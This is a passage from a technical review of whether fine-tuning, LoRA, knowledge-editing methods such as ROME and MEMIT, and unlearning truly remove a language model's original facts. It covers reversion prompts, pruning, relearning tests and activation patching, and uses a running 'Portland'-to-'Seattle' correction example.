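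The drop in ratings at higher ranks also suggests a problem with training. A lack of capacity can't explain the drop, because an adapter of rank 128 can represent any update that one of rank 32 can. Dennis and colleagues used the same learning rate for every adapter and raised α in proportion to the rank, which kept the scale γ at 2. By the earlier estimate, the first change in a layer's output is proportional to ηγr, so it was eight times larger at rank 128 than at rank 16. The high-rank adapters may have done worse because their training steps were too large.

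The procedures were new to the models, and none of the tests involved correcting a fact.

### Does LoRA learn less and forget less?

Researchers often cite Biderman and colleagues for the view that LoRA protects what a model already knows. Biderman's team trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics using LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and compared the results with full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters usually learned less than full fine-tuning. To measure forgetting, the team averaged the model's accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on programming instructions, this average was 0.509 for LoRA at rank 64 and 0.414 for full fine-tuning. After training on mathematics instructions, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.567 for LoRA at rank 256 and 0.559 for full fine-tuning.

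The training taught skills, and the tests of forgetting measured abilities that the training had not contradicted, so this comparison did not test whether LoRA leaves wrong beliefs in place. A developer correcting the Portland error trains directly on that fact, and the model can learn the correction while leaving other knowledge alone. Less forgetting in these tests therefore doesn't imply that a model trained with an adapter will keep the error.

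Later work narrowed the claim that LoRA "learns less." In 2025, *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reported experiments that varied the rank from 1 to 512 and tried several learning rates for each setting. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples, high-rank LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached the same loss. Adapters fell behind when the dataset exceeded their capacity, which happened sooner at low ranks. Pletenev and colleagues fitted 3,000 facts into a rank-one adapter, which suggests that a few thousand factual corrections are well within the range where LoRA should match full fine-tuning.

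The placement of adapters mattered more than their number of parameters. In a Thinking Machines experiment, adapters on only the attention matrices did worse than adapters on only the feed-forward matrices, even with nearly equal numbers of parameters (0.25 billion at rank 256 for attention, 0.24 billion at rank 128 for feed-forward). Adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones brought no further gain. This fits the evidence that feed-forward layers supply much of what a model recalls about a subject, but the experiment measured loss on instruction and reasoning data, not recall.

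*Beyond Perplexity* (2026) describes a test of factual retention that showed differences between adapter designs that were not visible in perplexity, a measure derived from the loss. A developer choosing where to place an adapter for corrections would do better to test the corrected facts directly than to rely on perplexity.

### The effect of the learning rate

Many apparent differences between adapters shrink or vanish once each one has a suitable learning rate. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, compared LoRA with 20 variants at eight learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 mathematics problems and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level questions:

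| Learning rate | LoRA | A better variant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 52.82 | LoRA-GA: 64.06 | 11.24 points |
| 0.0001 | 75.51 | LoRA+: 75.59 | 0.08 points |

At the lower learning rate, LoRA had learned little by the end of training. LoRA-GA chooses its starting weights so that its first gradients are about 100 times larger, which makes up for a low learning rate. At the higher rate, LoRA learned well without larger gradients, and no variant beat it by more than 0.08 points. Someone who had tested only the lower rate would have wrongly credited LoRA-GA's design for an advantage that came from larger steps. The tasks were mathematics, code, language understanding and image classification, so these results don't show that every variant corrects facts equally well. The comparison also used only one random seed per configuration.

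The scaling factor can mislead in the same way. Thinking Machines show that under Adam, with its small stabilising constant set to zero, some changes to α and the learning rates cancel exactly. Switching from LoRA to rsLoRA at rank 256 with the same α therefore has the same effect as multiplying B's learning rate by 16 and leaving A's unchanged. LoRA+ also gives B a higher learning rate, and with well-chosen rates it beat LoRA by only the 0.08 points mentioned earlier.

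Thinking Machines put the best learning rate for LoRA at about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) similarly reports that a Qwen2.5 model fully fine-tuned on a German task behaved like one trained with LoRA at about eight times the learning rate. The researchers then trained only the matrices that LoRA had modified, without limiting the rank, and the results followed those of full fine-tuning. The difference therefore came from the unrestricted rank of the update, not the choice of matrices.

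At equal learning rates, full fine-tuning changes a model more than LoRA does, and it may erase more for that reason alone. None of these comparisons tested models that had learned the corrected answer equally well, for instance at the point where each gives Seattle a probability of 99%, so they can't show whether one method leaves more of the original answer behind.

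## Does the original answer come back after a correction seems to work?

A developer can also look for the original answer directly, by taking a model that now answers "Seattle" and trying to make it answer "Portland" again. Researchers have done this in three ways, mostly with edited models:

| Test | What researchers do to the corrected model | Does it cover gradient fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|
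| Prompting | Mention the original answer before the question | Yes, as one of seven methods |
| Pruning | Remove part of the changed weights | Not for facts that the training targeted |
| Further training | Fine-tune the model on unrelated text | Yes, but the detailed record of replacement answers covers only ROME |

### Mentioning the original answer first

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a question but returns to the original when certain text comes first. If x is the question, a the added text and f′ the edited model, the two conditions are

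f′(x) = o* and f′(a + x) = o

They tried adding three kinds of text, each containing the original answer: a Wikipedia summary of that answer, up to three sentences long; the answer repeated several times; and a question asking whether the old fact is true. In their example, a model edited to name Donald Trump as president goes back to Joe Biden after the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The same test on the imaginary model would be "Is the Space Needle in Portland? The Space Needle is in the city of".

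The table shows the reversion rate for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on CounterFact facts, which is how often the model's answer returned to the original. PMET is an editing method in the same family as MEMIT, and r-ROME is a revised version of ROME.

| Method | After a Wikipedia summary | After repetition | After a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.45% | 30.68% | 29.07% |
| MEND | 35.16% | 34.47% | 33.73% |
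| ROME | 54.95% | 61.74% | 38.37% |
| MEMIT | 52.75% | 40.15% | 37.21% |
| PMET | 70.33% | 66.67% | 39.29% |
| r-ROME | 54.95% | 64.39% | 40.48% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.53% | 68.18% | 34.52% |

Without the added text, fine-tuning succeeded on 100% of these facts, and every other method succeeded on at least 94%. But this measure is lenient, because it only requires the new answer to be more probable than the original.

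Fine-tuning reverted less often than ROME here, perhaps because it pushed the model much harder towards the new answer. Xie and colleagues also tested neighbouring facts, whose answers should have stayed the same. The model still preferred the right answer on only 34% to 52% of these questions after fine-tuning, compared with 83% to 85% after ROME. A model that now places other buildings in Seattle too will seldom revert to answering "Portland", but it may still have the old association.

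Fine-tuning's results also varied a lot between models and fact sets:

| Model and facts | Success without added text | Reversion: summary | Reversion: repetition | Reversion: question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, CounterFact | 100% | 49% | 31% | 29% |
| LLaMA3-8B, ZsRE | 74–76% | 68% | 89% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 92–95% | 54% | 43% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | 69–78% | 49% | 47% | 37% |
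| Qwen2.5-14B, CounterFact | 94–96% | 45% | 40% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ZsRE | 69–86% | 36% | 24% | 27% |

On ZsRE, fine-tuning often failed even without the added text, so in some of the apparent reversions, the model had never learned to answer differently.

### A test set made of facts that revert

These percentages describe a selected set of cases, so they are not rates for facts in general. Xie and colleagues began with facts that the unedited model answered correctly. They edited each one with ROME, put the added text before the prompt, and kept only the cases in which the original answer came back. They did the same with MEMIT and MEND, then combined the three sets.

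Every case had therefore reverted after at least one of these three methods, so the three methods' reversion rates should add up to at least 100%, even if reversion is rare in general. In the LLaMA3 table, they add up to 143% when the added text was a summary, 136% when it was a repetition and 109% when it was a question. Since 109% is close to the minimum, few cases with an added question can have reverted after more than one method.

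The selection didn't use fine-tuning or AlphaEdit, so their rates have no such minimum. Those rates probably still overstate how often an ordinary fact would revert, because they come from facts and prompts on which another method had already failed. The selection also makes ROME look worse than fine-tuning, but it can't explain why AlphaEdit reverted more often than ROME under two of the three kinds of text.

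The samples are also small. All the LLaMA3 percentages for the Wikipedia summary match whole numbers of prompts out of 91, so the gap between fine-tuning and AlphaEdit is probably 45 versus 66 prompts. Xie and colleagues report how many cases they kept but not how many they started with, so a general rate can't be estimated from their results.

### Recall or copying?

In all three versions of the test, the prompt contains the word that counts as a reversion. A model that has just read "Portland" several times might repeat it without using any stored association. A control prompt could instead mention Tacoma, a city the model never gave as the answer. If the model then answered "Tacoma" about as often as it had answered "Portland", the test would mostly be measuring copying.

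To trace how the original answer returns, Xie and colleagues ran the edited model with and without the added text, and copied hidden states from the run with the text into the run without it. Copying early-layer states at the subject's last token mainly lowered the new answer's probability. Copying later-layer states at the last position of the prompt made the original answer more probable than the new one. Using the logit lens, they found that feed-forward blocks tended to lower the original answer's probability at that position, while a few late attention layers raised it.

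The researchers next switched off the attention heads whose output most favoured the original answer. In LLaMA3 edited with ROME, the original answer's average probability fell from 57% to 36%, and the new answer's rose from 16% to 21%. The original answer remained more probable in all six cases tested (three models, each edited with ROME and with MEMIT), so these heads explain only part of the reversion. They did not repeat this analysis on fine-tuned models.

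Xie and colleagues conclude that the heads, and certain directions in their output matrices, contain the original knowledge. Their results from the early layers suggest that the heads may instead be collecting the original answer from the added text, where it appears in full. Even with that text, the original answer ranked behind the new one at the subject's last token, so it may be barely present there. In the usual account of factual recall, late heads collect the answer from that position. Blocking the heads' attention to the added text would show which explanation is right.

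In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with AlphaEdit and two newer methods, RLEdit and UltraEdit. They then tested it with a fairer prompt, a multiple-choice question that listed both the original answer and the new one, sometimes with an option for "uncertain". In one example, the model wrote the new answer, "DC Universe", when it answered freely but chose the original, "New Gods", from the list. With all three methods, the model chose the new answer much less often than standard tests would suggest.

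After RLEdit, the new answer's log-probability on the edited prompts was 8.17 higher than the original's on average, which typically makes it about 3,500 times as likely, but the model still didn't prefer it in multiple choice. Gu and colleagues varied the order of the options to check for a bias towards one position. If the new fact had simply failed to transfer to another format, the model would be guessing, so a consistent choice of the original answer is better evidence that the old association still has an effect. But none of the three methods is ordinary fine-tuning.

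In a further test, Xie and colleagues used gradient training to make LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct less likely to state facts about chosen subjects, until it declined to answer questions about them. They then searched for a string of text that would bring each answer back, and kept 50 cases in which the search worked. In these cases, switching off certain directions in the late heads lowered the original answer's probability from 54% to 29%. The result is weak evidence of how easily a corrected fact would return, because the training deleted answers without teaching new ones and the search optimised each string to produce a particular answer.

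### Removing part of the changed weights

Pruning avoids the copying problem, because the prompt stays the same. The main example is the on/off mask of Holmov and colleagues. For ROME, they trained it on 3,000 edits by minimising

β × KL + max(0, s − 0.10) + max(0, 3 − [log P(o) − log P(o*)])

KL measures how far the pruned model's output probabilities are from the original model's, and β sets how much this term counts. The second term penalises removing more than a tenth of the weights, where s is the share removed. The third term becomes zero once the original answer is about 20 (e³) times as likely as the edited one.

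The table shows how often the original answer ranked above the edited one after pruning. In the last column's stricter test, the pruned model's top prediction had to match the unedited model's.

| Method and model | Weights removed | Original ahead, edits used in training | Original ahead, unseen edits | Same top prediction, unseen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
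| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

For MEMIT, which edits several layers, the mask covered only the last of them.

The training objective includes the original answers, so the mask might have learned to favour common answers instead of uncovering stored ones. The 3,000 ROME edits had only 236 different original answers, and the unseen edits came from the same ten relations. To test this, Holmov and colleagues tried the ROME mask on ten new relations. The original answer came out ahead for 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2. The drop in LLaMA-3.2 suggests that the mask had learned something specific to the training relations, but most of its effect carried over to the new ones.

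Measurements in GPT-2 XL support the researchers' view that edits work by drawing too much attention. ROME raised the edited layer's contribution to the answer's logit from 0.13 to 4.55, and later attention layers then added much more to the same answer. The mask removed the attention layers' added contribution but hardly changed what the later feed-forward blocks contributed. When the researchers kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

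The evidence for this explanation is weaker in LLaMA-3.2, where the edited answer's average probability after a ROME edit was 0.02%, compared with 87% in GPT-2 XL. That is implausibly low if the edits worked, so the measured token may not have been the one the model would write.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, removed ROME edits without any training and without using the original answers. They split the edited matrix into a sum of outer products, ordered from largest to smallest (a singular value decomposition), and deleted the largest few. Whatever returned must therefore have come from the model's own weights:

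| Model | Outer products deleted | Original output | Edited answer | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 95% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80% | 2% | 18% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 15 | 80% | 6% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 63% | 26% | 11% |

These figures may overstate how often a fact returned, because Youssef and colleagues compared only the next token. Some of the original outputs were also not answers. For example, one model completed "Bruce Fairbairn passed away at" with "the age of 8", and a match on "the" would count as a recovery. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to reverse chosen edits and leave the others in place.

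### Does the edited layer still hold the fact?

If pruning brings the original answer back, the model must still have stored it, but not necessarily in the layer that the edit changed. The one-matrix memory shows why. Suppose the matrix holds Portland under the key k, which has length 1, and R stands for everything else:

W = R + u(Portland)kᵀ

The rank-one edit described earlier adds (v − Wk)kᵀ, where v is a vector that gives Seattle the highest score. The result is

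W + ΔW = R + (v − Rk)kᵀ

Portland has cancelled out, so the edited matrix would be exactly the same if the original answer had been Tacoma. This edit therefore overwrites the association within that matrix, but the gradient steps in the earlier worked example left a trace of Portland.

ROME's actual edits are less clean than the one in this calculation. ROME finds v by gradient descent, so v may keep some trace of the old output, and R may hold the same fact under similar keys. Still, the calculation shows that an edit could erase a fact from one layer and leave it recoverable from others.

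The pruning experiments give some support to this possibility. Holmov and colleagues compared their mask with simpler rules, such as setting the largest weights in the edited matrix to zero. Removing about 40% of the weights in GPT-2 XL, or 50% in LLaMA, brought back the original answer in roughly 90% of cases. If that answer had depended on the edited matrix, this much damage should have weakened it too. Rules that removed whole groups of weights had to remove 90% to 100% of the layer to do as well. The researchers tried both zeroing weights and restoring their earlier values. If the 90% to 100% figure holds for zeroing, almost all of the preference for the original answer came from other layers.

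Results for AlphaEdit provide a similar hint. To recover 64% of the original outputs in LLaMA3-8B, Youssef and colleagues had to delete 2,162 of the 4,096 outer products in each edited matrix. It would be surprising if the facts were stored mainly in what remained of those matrices.

The mask therefore shows that ROME and MEMIT redirect the model as a whole, but it doesn't show that the edited layer kept the fact. A simple check would be to delete the same layer's matrix from the unedited model. If the model still output that Marie Curie discovered radium, other layers would be enough to produce the answer.

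If the surviving copies are in other layers, the high recovery rates after ROME may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning, which can change those layers too.

The nearest test with gradient training comes from Palit and colleagues, who removed the largest outer product from the change to each matrix and recovered facts that the training had not targeted. Their results with a small associative memory suggest that the same removal would do less to restore the original answer after a correction, because a correction changes an individual fact. In that memory, undoing the shift common to all facts restored group A, whose answers lay outside the range of the new ones. It barely helped group B, where changes specific to individual facts had done most of the damage.

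### Training on something else

The third test trains the corrected model further without first altering its weights. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) changed 50 facts and compared them with 100 native facts, meaning unedited facts the model had learned in pretraining. They edited the facts with ROME, MEMIT, MALMEN (a method similar to MEND) and ordinary gradient fine-tuning of a single layer. They then trained each model further on web text, other facts, film reviews or chat instructions.

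For Llama3-8B, they report the share of facts that the model still answered as before after training on instructions:

| How the new answers were taught | New answers kept | Native facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

The native facts had already fallen to about 80% when the researchers made the edits, and further training hardly affected them. The new answers started at 100%, but further training removed more than a third of those taught by fine-tuning and nearly two thirds of those taught by ROME.

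This kind of fine-tuning was narrower than a normal correction because it changed one matrix in one layer, one fact at a time, for at most 25 steps. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, new answers lasted as well as facts the model already knew when Wen and Zhang restricted the later training to layers after the 40th. A correction spread over many layers and taught in many wordings might last longer, but Wen and Zhang did not test one.

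Wen and Zhang also tracked what replaced the new answers that disappeared. In one example, they used ROME to make GPT-2 XL name Apple, instead of Microsoft, as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, then trained the model on web text:

| Stage | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|
| Before the edit | Microsoft 26%, Nokia 20%, "the" 11% |
| After the edit | Apple 99%, Nokia 0.4%, Google 0.1% |
| After 0.8 passes through the web text | Intel 18%, Apple 13%, IBM 6% |
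| After 2 passes | Intel 25%, Nokia 15%, Google 8% |

Averages over the 50 ROME edits show the same pattern. The edited answer became less likely, related terms became more likely, and the original answer stayed improbable. Wen and Zhang say that the original answer was also unlikely to return after the other methods, but they plot the probabilities only for ROME. They infer that ROME "works well on erasing the previous knowledge".

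The pruning results contradict this. Holmov and colleagues also used ROME on GPT-2 XL, and their mask put the original answer ahead for 82% of unseen edits. Youssef and colleagues recovered 87% of the original outputs in the same model by deleting a single outer product. So in most cases the original answers were still available just after the edit. If further training failed to restore them, either it erased them or what remained of the edit still suppressed them.

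The choice of training text may have made it harder for the original answer to return. To keep the text from contradicting the edits, Wen and Zhang removed every passage containing a significant word from the prompt or the true answer, so the model saw no passages about Microsoft but could still see passages about Intel or Nokia. This filtering can't be the whole explanation, though, because they also removed passages containing words from the native facts, and most of those facts survived.

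Windows Mobile is also an unusually weak example. In the main experiment, the true answer had to lead the runner-up by at least 10 percentage points before the edit, but Microsoft led Nokia by only about 6. With a lead that small, Microsoft might have lost first place during further training even without an edit.

Combining the two experiments would settle the question. After the further training, a researcher could delete the largest outer product from the edited matrix and ask the model again who developed Windows Mobile. If it answered "Microsoft", the original fact would have survived both the edit and the later training. If it still answered "Intel", the researcher could repeat the deletion on a copy saved before the further training to see whether the fact was recoverable then. Neither team ran this test, and it would be harder after ordinary fine-tuning, which changes more than one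 matrix.

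## Is the original fact still stored in the weights after fine-tuning?

Pruning can bring back an original answer when researchers know which weights an edit changed, but ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight in the model. The relearning test, which comes from research on unlearning, works no matter how many weights changed, because researchers only have to retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and check whether the others come back too.

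### Retraining on some facts to recover the rest

The test needs independent facts, such as the years Juan Carlos I became King of Spain (1975) and Pac-Man was released (1980), where knowing the first doesn't help anyone work out the second. Retraining on some dates can still bring back others because a single change may suppress many facts, much as the common shift described earlier hid facts that the training had not targeted.

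Deeb and Roger ran this test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with dates, exam questions and questions about hazardous knowledge. They retrained on 628 questions from each set and held back 157. They had unlearned the facts in three ways: with gradient difference, which raises the loss on the chosen facts while training on other text; with RMU; and by training on incorrect answers. To measure what came back, they gave the original model the same retraining and compared the two on the held-back questions:

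recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

The rate was at least 88% for every method on facts from pretraining, as long as the unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Much stronger unlearning with RMU ruined performance on other material but still left the dates recoverable.

The recovery rate includes lucky guesses. With four options, random guessing scores 25%. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is 81% of the way from 25% to 70%.

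Training on incorrect answers is the closest of the three methods to correction, but it taught several wrong answers to each question instead of one. Deeb and Roger wrote a statement for every wrong option, so the model was trained on statements that Juan Carlos became king in 1971, in 1973 and in 1978. This method also lowered accuracy less than the other two, so the model had less to recover. The result shows that training on different answers can leave the original stored, but a correction that repeats one answer in many wordings might remove more.

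Facts learned in fine-tuning behaved differently. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birthdays and then unlearned them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods, not far above guessing. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, in a way that is easy to reverse. Several of the newer experiments below first fine-tune facts into a model, so they may overstate how easily training erases a belief from pretraining.

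To check that the test can detect hidden facts, Deeb and Roger also built a model that they knew contained some. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of the birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays was 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. A recovery like this shows that the facts were still stored. But if each fact were hidden in a different place, retraining on some might not release the others, so a failed recovery doesn't show that the facts are gone.

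### How to read a relearning result

A model may also fail to recover facts because the unlearning has broken it. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), researchers retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Retraining raised accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions by 27 percentage points for the unlearning method RMU and by 30 for a variant of it. Versions whose general behaviour had collapsed recovered little, which could be mistaken for thorough erasure.

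A model with lower accuracy after unlearning also has more to regain from retraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares two methods at nearly equal accuracy on the forgotten facts. Retraining still recovered less with the newer method, so two models can seem to have forgotten equally well but differ in how much they still store.

A retraining test can also fail because it uses the wrong kind of sentences. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), retraining on sentences with the same syntax as the forgotten text restored almost all of the forgotten information within about 24 steps. Sentences that resembled the test questions had a much weaker effect. Someone testing a corrected model could therefore miss a stored answer by retraining on sentences unlike those used for the correction.

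The speed of relearning is harder to interpret. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) trained edited models directly on a secret they no longer revealed. They gave it a probability above 90% after one to three steps, but the unedited model also needed two. There is no step count for a model that had never seen the secret, so the edited models may have remembered it or just learned it quickly. Fifty steps of training on background text that left out the secret did not bring it back, although a probe could still detect it in the edited model.

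### Stored values and how the model reaches them

An answer can disappear because training changed what a layer stores, or because it changed which stored items the layer uses. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They treat a feed-forward block as a memory:

M = mV, where m = f(xK)

Here x is the hidden state entering the block, f is a nonlinear function, and K and V are weight matrices. Each row of V is a value vector, which makes certain tokens more likely. The matching number in m, called its coefficient, sets how strongly the block uses that vector.

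Hong and colleagues unlearned ten well-known concepts in each of two 7-billion-parameter models, using DPO and gradient difference. One of the concepts was Harry Potter. They then restored parts of the original model, several layers at a time, and measured how closely the output returned to the original. A score of 1 means a complete return and 0 means none:

| What they restored | Recovery score |
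|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs alone, with later coefficients held fixed | Up to about 0.08 in LLaMA2 and 0.2 in OLMo |
| Coefficients in the last few layers | 0.8 or more |
| Attention outputs and coefficients together | Above 0.9 |

They conclude that unlearning leaves the stored knowledge in place and changes how the model retrieves it. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the value vectors still work, since they produce nearly the original output when given the original coefficients. Those coefficients came from a run of the original model, which had largely worked out its answer by the last layers, so restoring them gives the unlearned model much of the answer.

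An intact value vector is also weak evidence that a particular fact is still stored. A vector that makes the model more likely to output "Portland" can be used to recall every fact about Portland. It could remain intact even if the model no longer connected the Space Needle to Portland, because that connection also depends on K and on earlier layers.

### Training only the layers that look up facts

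If training the whole model mostly changes retrieval, training only the parts that act before retrieval might change more of what the model stores. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Mechanistic Unlearning* with a task similar to correcting facts. They used gradient fine-tuning to teach three models a new, false sport for 16 or 64 athletes, while training them to keep the right sport for other athletes.

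In one version, they trained only the feed-forward layers where an athlete's sport first becomes readable from the hidden states, which they call the fact-lookup layers. In other versions, they trained the same number of parameters in components that causal tracing had picked out for their effect on the output, or trained the whole model. Causal tracing is the restoration method that Meng and colleagues used on GPT-2 XL.

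Guo and colleagues then retrained each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the original knowledge in models edited by training the causally traced components, but only about 20% in models edited by training the fact-lookup layers. The fact-lookup models were also much better at choosing the new sport in multiple-choice questions.

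Guo and colleagues got more direct evidence from probes, which they trained on athletes whose sport had not been changed and then applied to the edited athletes. In models trained on the causally traced components, the probes detected the original sport in the early layers for almost every edited athlete. In models trained on the fact-lookup layers, the probes detected the original sport far less often and detected the new sport in earlier layers.

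Training the whole model also left the original sport much easier to read in the early layers than fact-lookup training did. This result is the closest one here to ordinary full fine-tuning on a new answer, and it points to redirection, because the early layers still produced information about the old sport and later layers turned it into a different answer. However, the original sports were true facts from pretraining, and a stray error might have weaker support.

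The 20% figure doesn't prove that fact-lookup training erased the rest. If it is plain accuracy, it is below the 33% expected from guessing among the three sports, so the retrained models were probably still giving many of the new answers. The original sports could have been erased or only overridden. The test also failed on CounterFact, where retraining recovered almost nothing regardless of which components the researchers had trained.

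### The same layers in several languages

Layer choice also decided the outcome when Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, tried to remove chemistry knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on exam questions in seven languages, then applied RMU to a single layer, using only English, Spanish and Portuguese. The table shows the results in German, which the unlearning never used:

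| Layer changed | Chemistry, to be removed | History and law, to be kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 58% |
| 2 | 0% | 1% |
| 9 | 1% | 49% |
| 16 | 0% | 56% |
| 30 | 69% | 58% |

Changing layer 2 ruined the model's German, while changing layer 30 had almost no effect. Li and colleagues argue that the middle layers represent meaning in much the same way for every language, so a change there affects all of them. A correction made in those layers might spread from English to German, but the researchers did not teach the model new answers.

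Their evidence that the middle layers lost the knowledge comes from the logit lens, where the probability of the right answers in English fell from about 29% to 1.5%. But RMU works by scrambling hidden states, and Deeb and Roger recovered facts that looked equally lost after RMU. The German score also fell below the 5% the model scored before it learned the questions, so the unlearning did more than return the model to its earlier state.

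### The Unlearning Depth Score

A hidden state may still carry a fact that the logit lens can no longer read. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) introduces the Unlearning Depth Score to detect such cases. The score uses three models: a full model that has learned a set of facts about fictional authors, a retain model that has never seen those facts, and an unlearned model, which is the full model after unlearning.

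In the first stage, the researchers copy the retain model's hidden states into the full model, one layer at a time, at the positions where the full model predicts the answer. They record the drop in the answer's average log-probability, D₁(l), and keep only layers where it exceeds 0.05. In the second stage, they copy states from the unlearned model instead and record the drop D₂(l). The share of the fact erased at layer l is

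E(l) = D₂(l) / D₁(l), limited to between 0 and 1

and the score is an average that gives more weight to layers with a larger first drop:

score = Σ D₁(l)E(l) / Σ D₁(l)

A score of 1 means the unlearned model's states lower the answer's probability at least as much as those of a model that never learned the fact. A score of 0 means they don't lower it at all.

In one example, the answer was "historical fiction", and the unlearned model had learned to prefer "I don't know". The logit lens and patching gave very different results for most layers:

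| Layer | D₁ | D₂ | Share erased, by patching | Share erased, by logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 11% | 100% |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 11% | 100% |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 23% | 100% |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 25% | 25% |
| All layers kept | | | 21% | 80% |

Judged by the lens, training had erased most of the fact. But the full model could still use the hidden states to produce it.

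Lee and colleagues tested the score on 30 models that had learned the facts and 30 that had not. In pairs made of one model from each group, the score ranked the two models correctly 97% of the time, compared with 93% for the logit lens. A threshold of 0.77 separated the groups best.

The most relevant results for correcting facts compare different kinds of replacement answer. One model that had learned to say "I don't know" scored 0.076 overall, although it reached 0.624 on yes/no questions. A preference-based method that rewards plausible alternative answers scored 0.816 in its best configuration, above the threshold. Teaching a specific new answer may therefore change a model more deeply than teaching it to decline. However, these results come from a 1-billion-parameter model that had learned the facts through fine-tuning, so a belief from pretraining could be harder to erase.

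### Could the receiving model supply the answer?

The Unlearning Depth Score copies states into the full model, which already knows the facts. The full model's later layers may therefore complete a fact themselves, so a correct answer doesn't show that the copied state contained it. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *TULIP* against causal tracing and another earlier patching method. They don't mention the Unlearning Depth Score, but the objection applies to it too.

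The first stage of the score addresses part of the objection. It puts the retain model's states into the same full model, so if the full model could supply the answer on its own, the first drop would be small and the layer would have little weight in the score. This is probably why the earliest layers were excluded from the example.

But unlike the retain model, the unlearned model is a modified copy of the full model, so its states may contain a cue about the author that the full model's later layers can turn into the answer. A low score would then show that the full model can produce the answer from that cue, but not that the unlearned model can.

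Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by copying states into a model that has never seen the facts. That model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly on its own, presumably because many were easy to guess from the context, and 100% with a copied state. Copying a state from near the last layer is little more than copying the output. It is more informative that the answer was often complete by an intermediate layer, and that this layer varied widely between tokens.

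The copied states came from a model that still knew the facts. To test whether a fact remains after a correction, a researcher would copy states from the corrected model instead. For a belief from pretraining, it would be hard to find a receiving model that had never learned it.

### Overriding made-up facts

Researchers can control everything a model learns by training it from scratch on made-up facts. Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) did this in *Behemoth* with a 31-million-parameter model, then fine-tuned it to give new answers. A LoRA update of rank 32 was enough to change one answer, but changing ten answers in ten different ways took a rank of at least 64.

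Iofinova and Alistarh then tested whether changing one fact also changed connected facts. In one dataset, two attributes of each subject always matched, so either could be inferred from the other. When ROME changed the first attribute of a single subject, the second changed to match 90% of the time. In another test, they used fine-tuning to give every subject the same value for the first attribute. Full fine-tuning left the second attribute almost entirely unchanged, while lower-rank updates changed it more often.

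The researchers suggest that full fine-tuning changed the model's output without removing the original information. A simpler possibility is that the training itself kept the second attribute's old value in place. The researchers state that this attribute was not part of the training, but they also describe mixing in facts about the other attributes to preserve the model's accuracy, and those facts may have included the second attribute.

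Another dataset contained chains such as "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". Changing Mary's employer almost never changed her town. The model probably stored the town as a separate fact, because it could learn 120,000 subjects without such facts but only 80,000 with them, and working the towns out from the employers would have used very little capacity. The model still giving Mary's old town is therefore weak evidence that it still stores her old employer. Similarly, a corrected model that still recommends Portland's airport to Space Needle visitors may have a second error that nobody corrected.

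### Networks small enough to read

Researchers can look for the stored concept in the weights of even smaller networks. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognise logical clauses, each of which requires a certain group of inputs to be on. Every clause leaves a visible pattern in the first layer's weights.

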